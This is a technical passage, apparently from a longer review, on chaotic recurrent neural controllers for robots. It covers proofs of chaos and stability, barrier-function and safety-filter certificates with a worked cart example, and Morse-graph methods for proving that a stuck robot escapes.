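Their example is a single neuron with $k=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.004$, $a=0$ and $a_0=0.65$, which satisfies the conditions of both theorems. The neuron stopped settling when its self-connection $\omega$ was lowered to −0.033, and chaos appeared in simulation below about −0.06. At $\omega=-0.07$, the neuron's state is guaranteed to end up within about ±1.16.

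Chen and Aihara studied this network because engineers use its chaos to escape from poor solutions to optimisation problems. The self-connection starts strong and gradually weakens. They also prove that, in a network with symmetric connections, the state converges to a fixed point once the self-connection is weak enough. An engineer can therefore prove that the network is chaotic during the search and settles afterwards, though neither proof guarantees that the search finds a good solution.

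The proof of chaos also doesn't guarantee that the neuron will usually behave chaotically. The theorem requires a strong enough self-connection without specifying how strong, and Chen and Aihara's simulations contain many ranges of $\omega$ in which the neuron settles into a cycle. A system can meet this definition of chaos even if its typical trajectories are not chaotic. Chen and Aihara cite Li and Yorke's theorem that, in one dimension, a cycle of length three implies chaos. The logistic map with coefficient 3.83 has such a cycle, and so does the CFN unit with the steep input gate, yet typical trajectories of both settle into it. A designer who needs lasting irregular motion would have to prove that it occurs from typical starting points, not just that some chaotic trajectories exist.

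Fen and Tokmak Fen (2023), in *Persistence and Doubling of Chaotic Attractors in Coupled 3-Cell Hopfield Neural Networks*, make a different division between proof and evidence. They let one network of three tanh neurons drive another. For the second network without the drive, they show that the squared length of its state, $\lVert u\rVert^2$, changes at a rate of at most

$$-2\lVert u\rVert^2+26\sqrt3\,\lVert u\rVert$$

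This is negative whenever $\lVert u\rVert$ exceeds about 22.5, so the state always returns to a bounded region, and a weak enough drive doesn't change that. They also prove that the second network is sensitive to small differences, but the proof assumes that the first one is. They base that assumption on an earlier study, which found a positive Lyapunov exponent.

These proofs also depend on how the state is defined. *Building a Chaotic Proved Neural Network* (Bahi, Guyeux and Salomon, 2011) presents a network of on-off cells as the first neural network proved to be chaotic, although Chen and Aihara's proof is earlier. At each step, an outside list names one cell, and in the basic example the network flips it. Bahi and colleagues count the whole infinite list as part of the state, and the sensitivity comes from differences far down the list. If two copies use the same list but start with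 one cell different, they differ in exactly one cell forever. The definitions used for recurrent controllers treat the list as an input, so by those definitions the network doesn't amplify errors.

### Stable parts can form a chaotic loop

A controller without memory is trivially δISS, because it has no state in which two copies could differ. Suppose such a controller reads a position $x$ between 0 and 1 and commands the position $4x(1-x)$, and a motor moves there by the next step. The motor is also δISS, since two motors that receive the same command end up in the same place. Together they form the logistic map, which is chaotic. Young and Pugeault's chaotic walkers, whose SAC and TD3 policies had no memory, are a more realistic example.

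δISS compares trajectories with the same inputs, but in a closed loop, a small difference in the plant changes the sensor readings, so two copies of the controller soon receive different inputs. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) makes this explicit for recurrent networks that feed one another. They form a larger network with its own weight matrix, which an engineer has to test for contraction.

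Designers can aim for closed-loop stability from the start. D'Amico and colleagues apply their condition to the combined equations of controller and plant, and in some cases can make the loop δISS even when the plant isn't. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (*React to Surprises*, 2025) build learnable controllers that keep the closed loop stable for every choice of weights. They also found that outside disturbances can still destroy incremental stability in the most general setting they considered.

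A weaker target permits some irregular motion. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) describes controllers that keep the state in an invariant set, where trajectories need only come within a fixed distance of one another. Small-scale chaos could persist within that distance. Whether it would be large enough to free a trapped leg depends on the distance the designer accepts.

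### Should designers remove the chaos?

De Carli and colleagues regard chaotic behaviour in standard recurrent networks as an obstacle to using them in safety-critical control. Laurent and von Brecht provide evidence that removing chaos can reduce performance only slightly. They compared their non-chaotic CFN with an LSTM at predicting the next word of a text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, so lower is better. With 5 million parameters each, the CFN scored 106.3 and the LSTM 105.1 on one standard collection of text. On a larger one, the scores were 142.0 and 139.9.

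They also found that a trained LSTM was chaotic when it received no input but not when it read real text, where trajectories that started far apart came together after about 70 steps. They conclude that the ability to be chaotic can't explain the LSTM's success at this task. That conclusion is sound, but a language model receives a new word at every step, whereas a stuck robot's sensor readings may not change.

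Shibata takes the opposite position and designed Dynamic RL to keep the combined dynamics of the network and its surroundings chaotic throughout learning. The need for chaos is clearer in forecasting. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) notes that a network must have a positive Lyapunov exponent to reproduce a chaotic system on its own. A δISS network can't reproduce such a system on its own.

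Keeping the chaos makes training harder. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that if a recurrent network settles onto a chaotic attractor, the gradients used in standard training grow without limit as the training sequences get longer. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step, a gradient grows about 22,000-fold as it passes back through 100 steps. A reservoir avoids the problem because its recurrent connections stay fixed.

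Whether chaos helps seems to depend on the task. In *Task-specific programming of chaos in neural circuits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took simulated tanh reservoirs from order to chaos by varying how randomly they were wired. Ordered networks were best at classifying images, and chaotic ones were best at forecasting a chaotic signal. Networks near the boundary were best at relaying a changing signal to distant neurons, which required both speed and memory. In one network near the boundary, 180 swaps among its 6,015 connections made it chaotic, and undoing them ended the chaos. A robot could perhaps use such a switch to become chaotic only when it is stuck, but none of the three tasks involved control.

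δISS can prevent a stuck robot from freeing itself. Suppose the robot's sensor readings are constant while it is stuck. Its controller's trajectory and the same trajectory delayed by one step then receive identical inputs, so δISS makes them converge and the controller's memory settles at a single value. From then on, the controller sends the same command at every step. If that command doesn't free the robot, the controller can't produce a different one until its sensor readings change.

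One way round this is to generate the irregular signal separately and feed it to a δISS network as an extra input. The logistic map could supply the signal, with a coefficient chosen to leave a margin for error, and a DGN could learn how to combine it with the sensor readings. The commands could then keep changing even when the readings didn't. The network's memory would still depend only on its inputs, so an investigator could replay an accident from the sensor log and the exact value stored in the generator. An engineer would have to compare this design with one that uses random noise instead, since the DGN could use either.

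## Can the whole system be kept safe without predicting its path?

A bound on a network's memory often limits its commands too, but a robot with limited commands can still leave a safe area. Keeping the whole system safe requires a set of closed-loop states that no trajectory leaves. An engineer can prove that a set has this property by showing that a single step from any state in the set ends inside it. The proof doesn't require predicting the whole path, so the growth of small errors doesn't limit how long the guarantee holds.

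### One step that covers all later steps

Suppose a cart moves along a track according to

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad |u_t|\le 1$$

where $x$ is its distance from the middle and $u$ is the controller's command. If $a$ is below 1, the cart drifts back towards the middle when left alone, and if $a$ is above 1, it drifts away. The command comes from the logistic map's signal $s$, rescaled to $u=2s-1$ so that it lies between −1 and 1.

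With $a=0.9$, a cart that starts within 10 of the middle is still within 10 after one step, because

$$|0.9x+u|\le 0.9\times10+1=10$$

The same argument applies to every later step, so the interval from −10 to 10 is invariant. The cart's motion is chaotic because its command is chaotic, but the proof uses only the limit on the command. It therefore also covers random commands, constant commands, and commands from a network nobody has inspected.

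A barrier function extends this argument to sets of any shape by giving each state a number. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use a version for systems that move in steps. In its simplest form, it requires a function $B$ and three thresholds $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$ such that

- $B(x)\le\gamma$ at every allowed start,
- $B(x)\ge\eta$ at every unsafe state, and
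- whenever $B(x)\le\delta$, the next state also has $B\le\delta$, whatever the input.

If the cart starts within 5 of the middle and the track ends at 12, then $B(x)=|x|$ works with $\gamma=5$, $\delta=10$ and $\eta=12$. A reachability tool has to follow the states up to a chosen time, but these conditions don't involve time.

The bound of 10 is loose on one side, because it allows for a command that stays at 1 forever. The chaotic signal can't do that, since each command determines the next by $u_{t+1}=1-2u_t^2$. Over two steps,

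$$x_{t+2}=0.81\,x_t+0.9\,u_t+1-2u_t^2\le 0.81\,x_t+1.102$$

so a cart that starts in the middle never gets further than 5.8 in the positive direction. The bound of −10 can't improve, because a signal that starts at exactly 0 holds the command at −1 forever. Alavi and colleagues' general method also allows certificates that check several steps at once.

### When limited commands are not enough

With $a=1.1$, the cart accelerates away from the middle. At $x=10$, the strongest braking command just holds it in place, since $1.1\times10-1=10$. Beyond 10, the cart moves further out at every step whatever the controller does.

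Suppose the cart is at 9 and the chaotic signal starts from 0.3. The first two commands are −0.4 and 0.68, which move the cart to 9.5 and then 11.13. Full braking from there moves it to 11.24, 11.37 and 11.50, and on the sixth step it passes the end of the track at 12.

This is the usual outcome. After $n$ steps, the cart's position is

$$x_n=1.1^n\left(x_0+\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{u_k}{1.1^{\,k+1}}\right)$$

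The factor in front grows without limit, so the cart stays on the track forever only if the bracket shrinks to zero. For any given signal, this happens from exactly one starting position. Limiting the commands therefore keeps the cart safe when $a=0.9$ but almost never when $a=1.1$.

Alavi and colleagues distinguish robustly safe systems, which avoid danger under every possible input, from safely controllable ones, which avoid danger under some choice of inputs. If the cart starts within 10, it is robustly safe with $a=0.9$ but only safely controllable with $a=1.1$. In the second case, a proof must account for how the controller chooses its commands.

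### Tight bounds on a chaotic attractor

Finding a barrier function for a complicated chaotic system takes a computer. Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, did this for the Lorenz equations:

$$\dot x=10(y-x),\qquad \dot y=28x-y-xz,\qquad \dot z=xy-\tfrac83 z$$

To bound a quantity $\Phi$, such as $x$, he looks for a function $V$ of the state, a number $C$ and a positive number $\lambda$ that satisfy two inequalities at every state:

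$$V\ge\Phi,\qquad C-V-\lambda\dot V\ge0$$

Here $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory. Wherever $V$ exceeds $C$, the second inequality forces it to fall, and the excess shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/\lambda}$. In the long run, neither $V$ nor $\Phi$ can exceed $C$.

One of Goluskin's certificates is short enough to check by hand. It proves that $z$ can't stay negative, by taking $\Phi=-z$, $V=-z+x^2/20$, $C=0$ and $\lambda=3/8$. Then $V-\Phi=x^2/20$, which is never negative. Substituting the Lorenz equations gives $\dot V=\tfrac83z-x^2$, so

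$$C-V-\lambda\dot V=z-\frac{x^2}{20}-z+\frac{3x^2}{8}=0.325\,x^2\ge0$$

For harder bounds, a computer searches for the coefficients of a polynomial $V$. Testing whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, so the program requires both expressions to be sums of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative. For each fixed $\lambda$, the search is then an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The table gives some of Goluskin's results, converted back to the original units.

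| Upper bound on | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Largest value found numerically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 33.3 | 19.84 | 19.83 | 19.83 |
| $y$ | 28.9 | 27.69 | 27.69 | 27.69 |
| $z$ | 56.9 | 48.45 | 48.36 | 48.36 |

For all 13 quantities he bounded from above, the degree-4 bounds were accurate to at least two digits and the degree-6 bounds to at least four. He also found that a ball of radius about 32.7 contains the whole attractor.

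The extreme values in the last column come from trajectories that leave the unstable resting point at the origin. Ordinary simulation was much less accurate, with ten million steps from random starts giving only one or two correct digits. Simulation can also underestimate the maximum. A verifier needs a bound that is never too low, which the certificate provides.

A tighter bound also lets a designer use more of the command range. If the Lorenz variable $x$ drove the cart, dividing it by 20 would keep the command within ±1. With $a=0.9$, the cart would then stay within 10, and the two proofs together would cover the generator and the cart. With only the degree-2 bound, the designer would have to divide $x$ by 33.4, and the command would never use more than about 60 per cent of its range.

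The computed bounds are not yet strictly proven because the solver rounds its numbers. Goluskin notes that interval arithmetic could make such calculations rigorous, but he did not use it here.

### Why learned controllers are harder

A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has up to $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. For the three Lorenz variables, degree 8 allows 165. Goluskin also studied a nine-variable model of a fluid that behaves chaotically for a long time before settling. Degree 8 allows 24,310 coefficients for that model, although symmetries reduce the number. His upper bound on the energy of the disturbance fell from 2.146 at degree 2 to 1.112 at degree 8, while the largest value in simulation was 1.039. Degree 10 gave inaccurate results because of numerical problems. For the 256 neurons of the chaotic reservoir that Matsuki and colleagues trained, even degree 4 would allow about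 186 million coefficients, before counting the plant's variables.

The method also requires polynomial equations, whereas the reservoir uses tanh. A network can replace the polynomial as the barrier function, but someone then has to verify the network. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this for plants of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$. In their convention, a barrier function $h$ is positive or zero inside the invariant set and negative at every unsafe state. At every state in the set, they check that

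$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\max_u\ \nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)u+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The first two terms give the fastest rate at which an allowed command can raise $h$. The inequality lets $h$ fall while the state is well inside the set, but requires a command that stops the fall at the edge.

The tool divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. It bounds the network and its slopes by linear functions in each piece, and splits any piece where the result is inconclusive. For one network with two layers of 64 neurons, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 for an established solver. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while the established solver ran out of time on it. The slowest test took about 36 minutes and examined three million pieces, which suggests that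 the work can grow quickly. The published benchmarks include systems with two state variables and a cart-pole system with four.

The inequality shows that a safe command exists at every state in the set, but not that a particular learned controller chooses it. This is a weaker result, but the calculation doesn't involve the controller, so the size of its network and the chaos in its memory don't matter.

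Alavi and colleagues certify far larger systems by assuming that the plant is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. The cart is monotone, so its largest position and largest command together give its largest next position, and checking that one combination is enough to bound the next position from above. They certified a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables in 13 minutes, with 13,666 simulator calls. Another method would have needed at least on the order of $2^{13659}$ samples.

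The logistic map isn't monotone, because its output falls as $x$ rises above 0.5. An engineer could still apply the method to a monotone plant and treat the chaotic command as an arbitrary input. The method also requires that danger come from values that are too high, like traffic density above a threshold. It doesn't cover a staircase in the middle of a room, since a robot can pass it on either side.

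Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli, 2023) uses this idea to track upper and lower bounds on a closed loop's state, which takes twice as many variables. In a chaotic loop those bounds would move apart, so the method would have the same limited horizon as other reachability tools.

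### Overriding the controller near the edge

If a controller might choose unsafe commands, engineers can check each one before it reaches the motors. A safety filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces the others. For the cart with $a=1.1$, the filter allows a command only if

$$|1.1x+u|\le10$$

The filter allows every command when the cart is within about 8.2 of the middle. At 9.5, it allows no command above −0.45, so it would have replaced the command of 0.68 that sent the cart to 11.13.

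A common design for continuous motion takes the controller's command and applies the closest command that satisfies the barrier inequality. With a suitable barrier function, this keeps the plant in the safe set whatever the controller outputs.

An alternative is to switch controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such run-time checks to complement testing and verification when a complete proof about the learned parts is infeasible.

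The chaotic controller can then have any number of neurons, but the engineer still has to verify the filter or the backup, and the result depends on the model of the plant. With a random push of up to 0.05 per step, the region in which braking can hold the cart shrinks from ±10 to ±9.5. If instead the true value of $a$ is 1.12, the region is ±8.3, so a backup that starts braking at 9 acts too late.

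*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the opposite problem: a backup is of little practical use if its verified region is much smaller than the true one. If engineers could verify the cart's backup only within ±2, the filter could block some commands whenever the cart was more than about 0.9 from the middle, and it would cut the chaotic search short almost as soon as it began.

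Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use a monitor to check a barrier network during operation. The monitor needs no access to the controller and checks only a region just ahead of the current state. This takes far less computation than verifying the network over the whole state space, but it guarantees safety only over a limited time ahead. If the check fails, the robot still needs a backup that can act in time.

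### What a filter does for an agent that explores

A filter restricts exploration, so it might also stop an agent from learning its task well. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. They assume a perfect filter, which intervenes only when a command could take the system out of the largest set in which it can remain safe forever. If training starts inside that set, they show that:

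- the agent stays in the set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses,
- an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary tasks of the same kind also converges with the filter, and
- the best policy learned with the filter, and run with the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy.

On Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, the filtered agents committed no safety violations during training. After training, they performed as well as or better than agents trained without a filter.

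Unlike a proof about fixed weights, the safety result covers any sequence of policies, so it still holds if the agent keeps learning after deployment. This matters for agents such as Shibata's, which got out of a corner only while learning stayed on.

A perfect filter is hard to build for a complicated robot. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned estimate of safety instead. Its filter searches for a command close to the proposed one that is safe according to the estimate. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. Because the agent trains and operates with the same filter, it learns to avoid needless overrides. However, Oh and colleagues' guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to a learned filter, which can make mistakes.

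### How a filter can trap the robot

A filter can create new places for a robot to get stuck, even though the chaos is meant to free it. The cart with $a=1.1$ is an extreme case. When the chaotic command would carry it past 10, the filter reduces the command just enough to leave the cart at exactly 10. The only command allowed there is −1, so the filter replaces whatever the controller proposes with −1, which holds the cart at 10 permanently.

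For a given signal, only one starting position keeps the cart within the limits without a filter. If the filter is on, the cart therefore ends in this deadlock, at 10 or −10, from every other start within the limits. The filter is perfect by Oh and colleagues' definition, and their theorem still holds. An agent trained for a reward could learn to brake earlier, but a signal generator that doesn't use the cart's position can't.

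Most robots have more room to manoeuvre. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that would reach their goal from anywhere if there were no obstacles. It proves that a safety filter can create new resting points only on the edge of the safe set, where the filter exactly cancels the controller's push into the boundary. Choosing a different barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove these points. Filters can also make the robot loop endlessly or move ever further away.

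For motion in a plane around a bounded obstacle, they show that the number of unwanted resting points is odd if the points are isolated and not borderline cases. So there is always at least one. More than half are saddles, which attract the robot along some directions and repel it along others. The rest are stable and trap any robot that comes near.

For example, suppose a robot's goal is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at $(3,0)$. The controller outputs the velocity $(-x,-cy)$, where $c$ sets how strongly it corrects sideways errors. The filter removes any part of the velocity that would take the robot into the obstacle. A robot that approaches from the right along the line $y=0$ stops at $(4,0)$, with the obstacle between it and the goal.

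If $c$ is below 4, this point is a saddle, and the slightest sideways movement sends the robot round the obstacle, so almost any irregular signal would free it. If $c$ is above 4, the point is stable because the sideways correction pulls the robot back. With $c=5$, the robot has to move 41 degrees round the obstacle before it can continue to its goal.

Chaos could still free the robot in that case, because the filter doesn't restrict movement along the obstacle's edge. A steady push along the edge would have to exceed about 0.27, compared with the forward speed of 4 that the filter cancels. The push would also have to last long enough in one direction, because a signal that reverses at every step would mostly cancel itself out, even if it were chaotic.

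### Remedies for deadlock

For the cart, a backup that holds control for longer solves the problem. Suppose that whenever a command would take the cart past 9, the monitor switches to full braking until the cart reaches the middle, where the chaotic signal takes over again. The first braking step takes a cart at 9 to 8.9. The cart never passes 9 or stays at the edge, but each return to the middle interrupts the search for up to 25 steps.

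Engineers can also design the controller to remove stable resting points. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, tune the controller and filter together, using simulated runs and a penalty that rises when the robot fails to approach its goal. Every tuning step keeps the controller stable when it runs without the filter. In their obstacle tests, the tuning could eliminate unwanted stable resting points while keeping the robot safe. In the round-obstacle example, lowering $c$ from 5 to 3 would have the same effect. But the paper's method for keeping the controller stable covers only linear plants and controllers. A saddle is also the best possible result around an obstacle, because the shape of the free space rules out a smooth controller that reaches the goal from every starting point.

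Other remedies address robots that block one another. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) specify how much each robot yields to the others, and derive conditions on this choice and on the controller that rule out deadlock. Because the robots can brake only so hard, their controller sometimes has to relax the barrier inequality. They prove a bound on this relaxation and enlarge the safety margin to cover it.

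*FORMULA* (2026) breaks deadlocks after they form. It detects one when a robot hardly moves while the safety constraints dominate its decisions. It then disturbs the robot's target position, not its motor commands, until the conflict eases. A designer could use a chaotic signal for the disturbance. This would resemble the six-legged robot AMOS-WD06, whose circuit becomes chaotic when a foot loses contact with the ground, except that every command would still pass through the filter.

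### A robot that needs its chaos

For AMOS-WD06, the safe set might include limits on joint angles, body tilt and the distance between neighbouring legs. A filter could check each command against those limits, and the backup might stop the trapped leg while the other five support the body. The engineer would need a model of how the feet contact the ground, but not a forecast of the leg's path.

The safety limits could still stop the search from finding a way out. A trapped leg makes larger strokes than usual, and a conservative filter might block the stroke that would free it. If every way out of the hole lies outside the verified region, no controller can free the leg without breaking the safety rule, whether it uses chaos or random noise.

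None of the certificates described here covers a closed loop that depends on chaos to do its job. Goluskin's Lorenz system has no controller, Vertovec and colleagues certify barriers without testing a particular controller, and Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists. The chaotic cart with $a=0.9$ has a complete containment proof, but its chaos serves no purpose. A proof for a robot like AMOS-WD06 would have to combine a verified filter with a realistic model of the trapped leg, and the filter would have to allow the movements that free the leg.

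## Can we prove that the agent will get unstuck?

A robot that never moves can satisfy every containment guarantee, because it stays off the stairs and within its joint limits. But it does nothing useful, like the cart that its safety filter held at the edge of the track. An operator who needs the robot to finish its task therefore also needs an escape guarantee.

Proving escape requires more information than proving containment. The cart's containment proof covered every controller that respects the command limit, including one that always sends zero and never frees anything. To prove escape, an engineer must describe what the controller does and how the trap responds.

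The simplest escape proof is a countdown. The engineer assigns every stuck state a nonnegative number and shows that each step inside the trap lowers it by at least 1. A robot that starts at 7 can then spend at most seven more steps in the trap. No countdown covers every start for the wheeled robot that steers by the logistic map, because a signal of 0.75 stays at 0.75 and its number can't fall.

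### Cells, arrows and recurrent groups

A Morse graph shows from which states a countdown exists. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, build one for a robot controller in four steps:

1. Divide the state space of the closed loop into cells.
2. For each cell, compute a collection of cells that certainly contains every state the loop can reach from it after a short, fixed time. Draw an arrow to each of them.
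3. Find the recurrent groups. In such a group, the arrows lead from every cell to every other and back again. A single cell with an arrow to itself also counts.
4. Follow the arrows from each cell to see which recurrent groups a trajectory from there can reach. The Morse graph keeps only the groups and the routes between them.

For the second step, Vieira and colleagues simulate the loop from the corners of each cell. Every state in a cell of diameter $d$ lies within $d/2$ of some corner. If the simulated step magnifies distances by at most a factor $L$, every state lands within $Ld/2$ of where some corner lands, so Vieira and colleagues include all cells within that distance.

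Suppose that a trap has $N$ cells and no recurrent group. A trajectory that stayed for more than $N$ steps would enter some cell twice, and the arrows between the two visits would form a loop. A trap with no recurrent group has no loops, so every trajectory leaves within $N$ steps.

Each arrow covers only one short step, so errors don't accumulate from step to step. Chaos limits how long a tool can follow one set of states, but it doesn't put a time limit on this argument. Stretching does add arrows, and the engineer may need smaller cells to avoid false loops.

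### An escape proof with twenty cells

The wedged robot is simple enough to analyze by hand. It stays wedged until its signal exceeds 0.9, so the trap consists of the signals from 0 to 0.9.

With cells 0.1 wide, the trap contains three recurrent groups. The first is the cell next to 0, and the second is the cell from 0.7 to 0.8, which contains 0.75. The third is a loop through the cells that start at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. No real signal circulates among these three cells, and the loop appears because the cells are too coarse. With twenty cells of width 0.05, the loop disappears, and only the cell next to 0 and the two cells that meet at 0.75 are still recurrent.

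The arrows now prove that every signal starting between 0.1 and 0.2, between 0.3 and 0.7, or between 0.8 and 0.9 passes 0.9 within three steps. Paths from the rest of the trap can lead to one of the recurrent groups, so the graph gives no limit on how long a signal starting there takes to escape. Smaller cells would shrink these undecided regions but never remove them, because a signal at exactly 0 or 0.75 stays there forever.

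### Does anything really stay there?

A recurrent group may contain a trajectory that stays in it forever, or it may be another artifact of using coarse cells. The Conley index can prove that such a trajectory exists. For example, on the interval from 0.7 to 0.8, the logistic map sends the left end to 0.84 and the right end to 0.64. The image covers the whole interval with its ends swapped, so by continuity some point in between maps to itself and so stays in the interval forever.

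The index extends this argument to any number of dimensions. All states that have left the region count as a single point. For the interval, this joins the two ends into a loop, which the map wraps once around itself backwards. The index represents this wrapping as the number −1. If every trajectory left the interval, repeated steps would eventually carry the whole loop to the outside point, and the number would be 0. In higher dimensions, software calculates similar numbers for loops, hollow shells and their higher-dimensional analogues.

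*A Homological Approach to Dynamics* (Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst, 2026) explains that a non-trivial index proves that something persists in the region. A trivial index does not show whether anything does. In the logistic map, for example, signals can leave the cell next to 0 only at its right-hand end, so there is no loop and the index is trivial, yet a signal of 0 stays there forever. To prove that a recurrent group is empty, an engineer has to refine the cells until the group disappears.

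If the index inside the trap is non-trivial, the agent never escapes from at least one starting state. Any guarantee of escape must therefore exclude some starting states or give only a probability of escape.

The result still holds if the model has errors, provided that the arrows allow for them. Kalies and colleagues analysed a population model with two variables and complicated, possibly chaotic behaviour. They used $2^{23}$ cells, about 8.4 million, and interval arithmetic to enclose the image of each cell for every parameter value in a range. They then used the index to prove that one region contains a cycle of period three for every value in that range.

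### Pendulums, cars and a two-link robot

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on three simulated machines: a pendulum, a car that can't reverse, and an acrobot, which is a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint. For each, they looked for the starting states from which the controller reaches its goal. The table compares the share of these states they found with the share found by a neural network trained for the same purpose.

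| Machine and controller | State variables | Morse graph | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, classical | 2 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 98.5% | 30.2% |
| Car, learned | 3 | 100% | 91.5% |
| Car, hand-designed for cars that can reverse | 3 | 86.7% | 10.2% |
| Car, classical | 3 | 0% | 7.6% |
| Acrobot, learned then classical | 4 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The classical car controller scored zero because the cells were too coarse. One recurrent group filled 74 per cent of the state space, and the method could prove nothing about where trajectories went. The network scored higher, but that isn't necessarily better, since the network also labelled some failing starts as successes.

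With the learned controller, a car that arrived at the goal facing the wrong way drove a loop to correct its heading. This looked like recurrent motion on a coarse grid, but a finer grid showed that the car eventually finished. A coarse grid can therefore make a slow escape look like a permanent trap.

These results are not quite proofs, because the set of arrows is guaranteed to be complete only if $L$ is a true upper bound, and Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually have only an estimate. All the controllers were also meant to settle at a goal, and none used chaos to search for a way out.

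The number of cells is the main obstacle to applying the method to larger machines. The acrobot, which has four variables, needed 2.1 billion simulated steps. A controller with memory adds a dimension for each memory unit, so even splitting each neuron's range in two would produce about $10^{77}$ cells for the 256-neuron reservoir of Matsuki and colleagues.

### From 67 dimensions to two

One way around this is to compress the state with a neural network. In *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder that turns each state of a robot into two numbers, and a second network that predicts how those numbers change. They then built the Morse graph in this two-dimensional latent space. They tested the method on a simulated humanoid that learns to stand up, which has 67 state variables, and on recordings of a real three-fingered hand pushing a cube, which have 96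 state variables.

When the method predicted that the humanoid would succeed, it was right 91 per cent of the time, and it found 91 per cent of the successful starts. For the hand, the figures were 90 and 97 per cent. But the humanoid succeeded from most starts, so a version with three latent dimensions was still right 89 per cent of the time when it labelled every valid state a success. On a harder task, in which the hand had to lift the cube, only 65 per cent of the predicted successes were real.

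Increasing $L$ should make the predictions more cautious. Doubling it for the humanoid raised accuracy only from 91 to 92 per cent, but cut the share of successful starts found from 91 to 56 per cent. This suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the learned compression, which extra arrows don't correct. The paper states that its estimates are not conservative, so they can't serve as a guarantee.

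A theorem by Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, specifies how accurate the compression would have to be. Let $f$ be the true one-step map, $E$ the encoder and $g$ the learned map in latent space. Suppose that $g$ sends a latent region $N$ into its own interior with a margin of $\tau$. If

$$\sup_{x\in E^{-1}(N)} d\big(g(E(x)),\,E(f(x))\big)<\tau$$

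then the real states that $E$ places in $N$ also form a region that trajectories never leave. The left-hand side is the largest error the latent model makes anywhere in the region.

If that region lies inside a trap, the robot is stuck permanently. The same error bound could also support a proof of escape. An engineer would widen every latent cell's image by the largest error and check that the trap still contains no recurrent group. The encoder would also have to give stuck and free states different codes, because a proof in latent space can't distinguish two states with the same code.

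Bailon and colleagues think the bound is impossible or computationally intractable to check in practice, at least without further assumptions, so they present their approach as a numerical method, which can still be informative. They simulated an equation with two stable patterns using 64 variables. A three-dimensional latent model predicted the wrong final pattern for only 0.07 per cent of starting states, but gave no answer for about 40 per cent.

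Symmetry offers a more reliable way to reduce the dimension. In *An Equivariant Approach to Topological Dynamics*, Rivas, Iwasaki and Vasudevan (2026) studied a quadrotor whose controller should point its thrust straight up. The dynamics are the same after any rotation about the vertical axis, so they needed to track only the height of the thrust direction. This took $2^7$ cells, compared with $2^{84}$ for a grid of the same resolution over all twelve dimensions. For one controller gain, the graph showed that the thrust direction would get stuck circling the vertical without ever reaching it. But they estimated the latent model's error from samples, so they describe this result as observed, not proved. The method also needs an exact, known symmetry, which a robot with its foot in an irregular hole doesn't have.

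Contact with the ground also makes the proof harder, because it changes the motion abruptly. In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025) learned a model from 50 recorded trajectories of a system that switches between four sets of rules. A standard statistical method that assumes smooth motion produced 19 recurrent groups. Many were spurious, and any spurious group could block an escape proof. A model with explicit switches reproduced the correct graph. *Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends Morse graphs and the Conley index to systems that jump, including an oscillator that hits a stop, though for the oscillator it only describes the dynamics that the computation suggests.

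### The starts that never escape

A chaotic attractor normally contains many unstable cycles. If one of them lies entirely inside the trap, a robot that starts exactly on it stays there, so no grid, however fine, can prove that the robot escapes from every starting point.

For the wedged robot, we can list every such start. The twenty-cell graph shows that a signal that never passes 0.9 must eventually remain in the cell next to 0 or in the two cells around 0.75. Small deviations grow in both places, so the signal must land exactly on 0 or 0.75. Working backwards gives the full list:

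$$0,\quad 0.75,\quad 0.25,\quad 0.0670,\quad 0.0170,\ \dots$$

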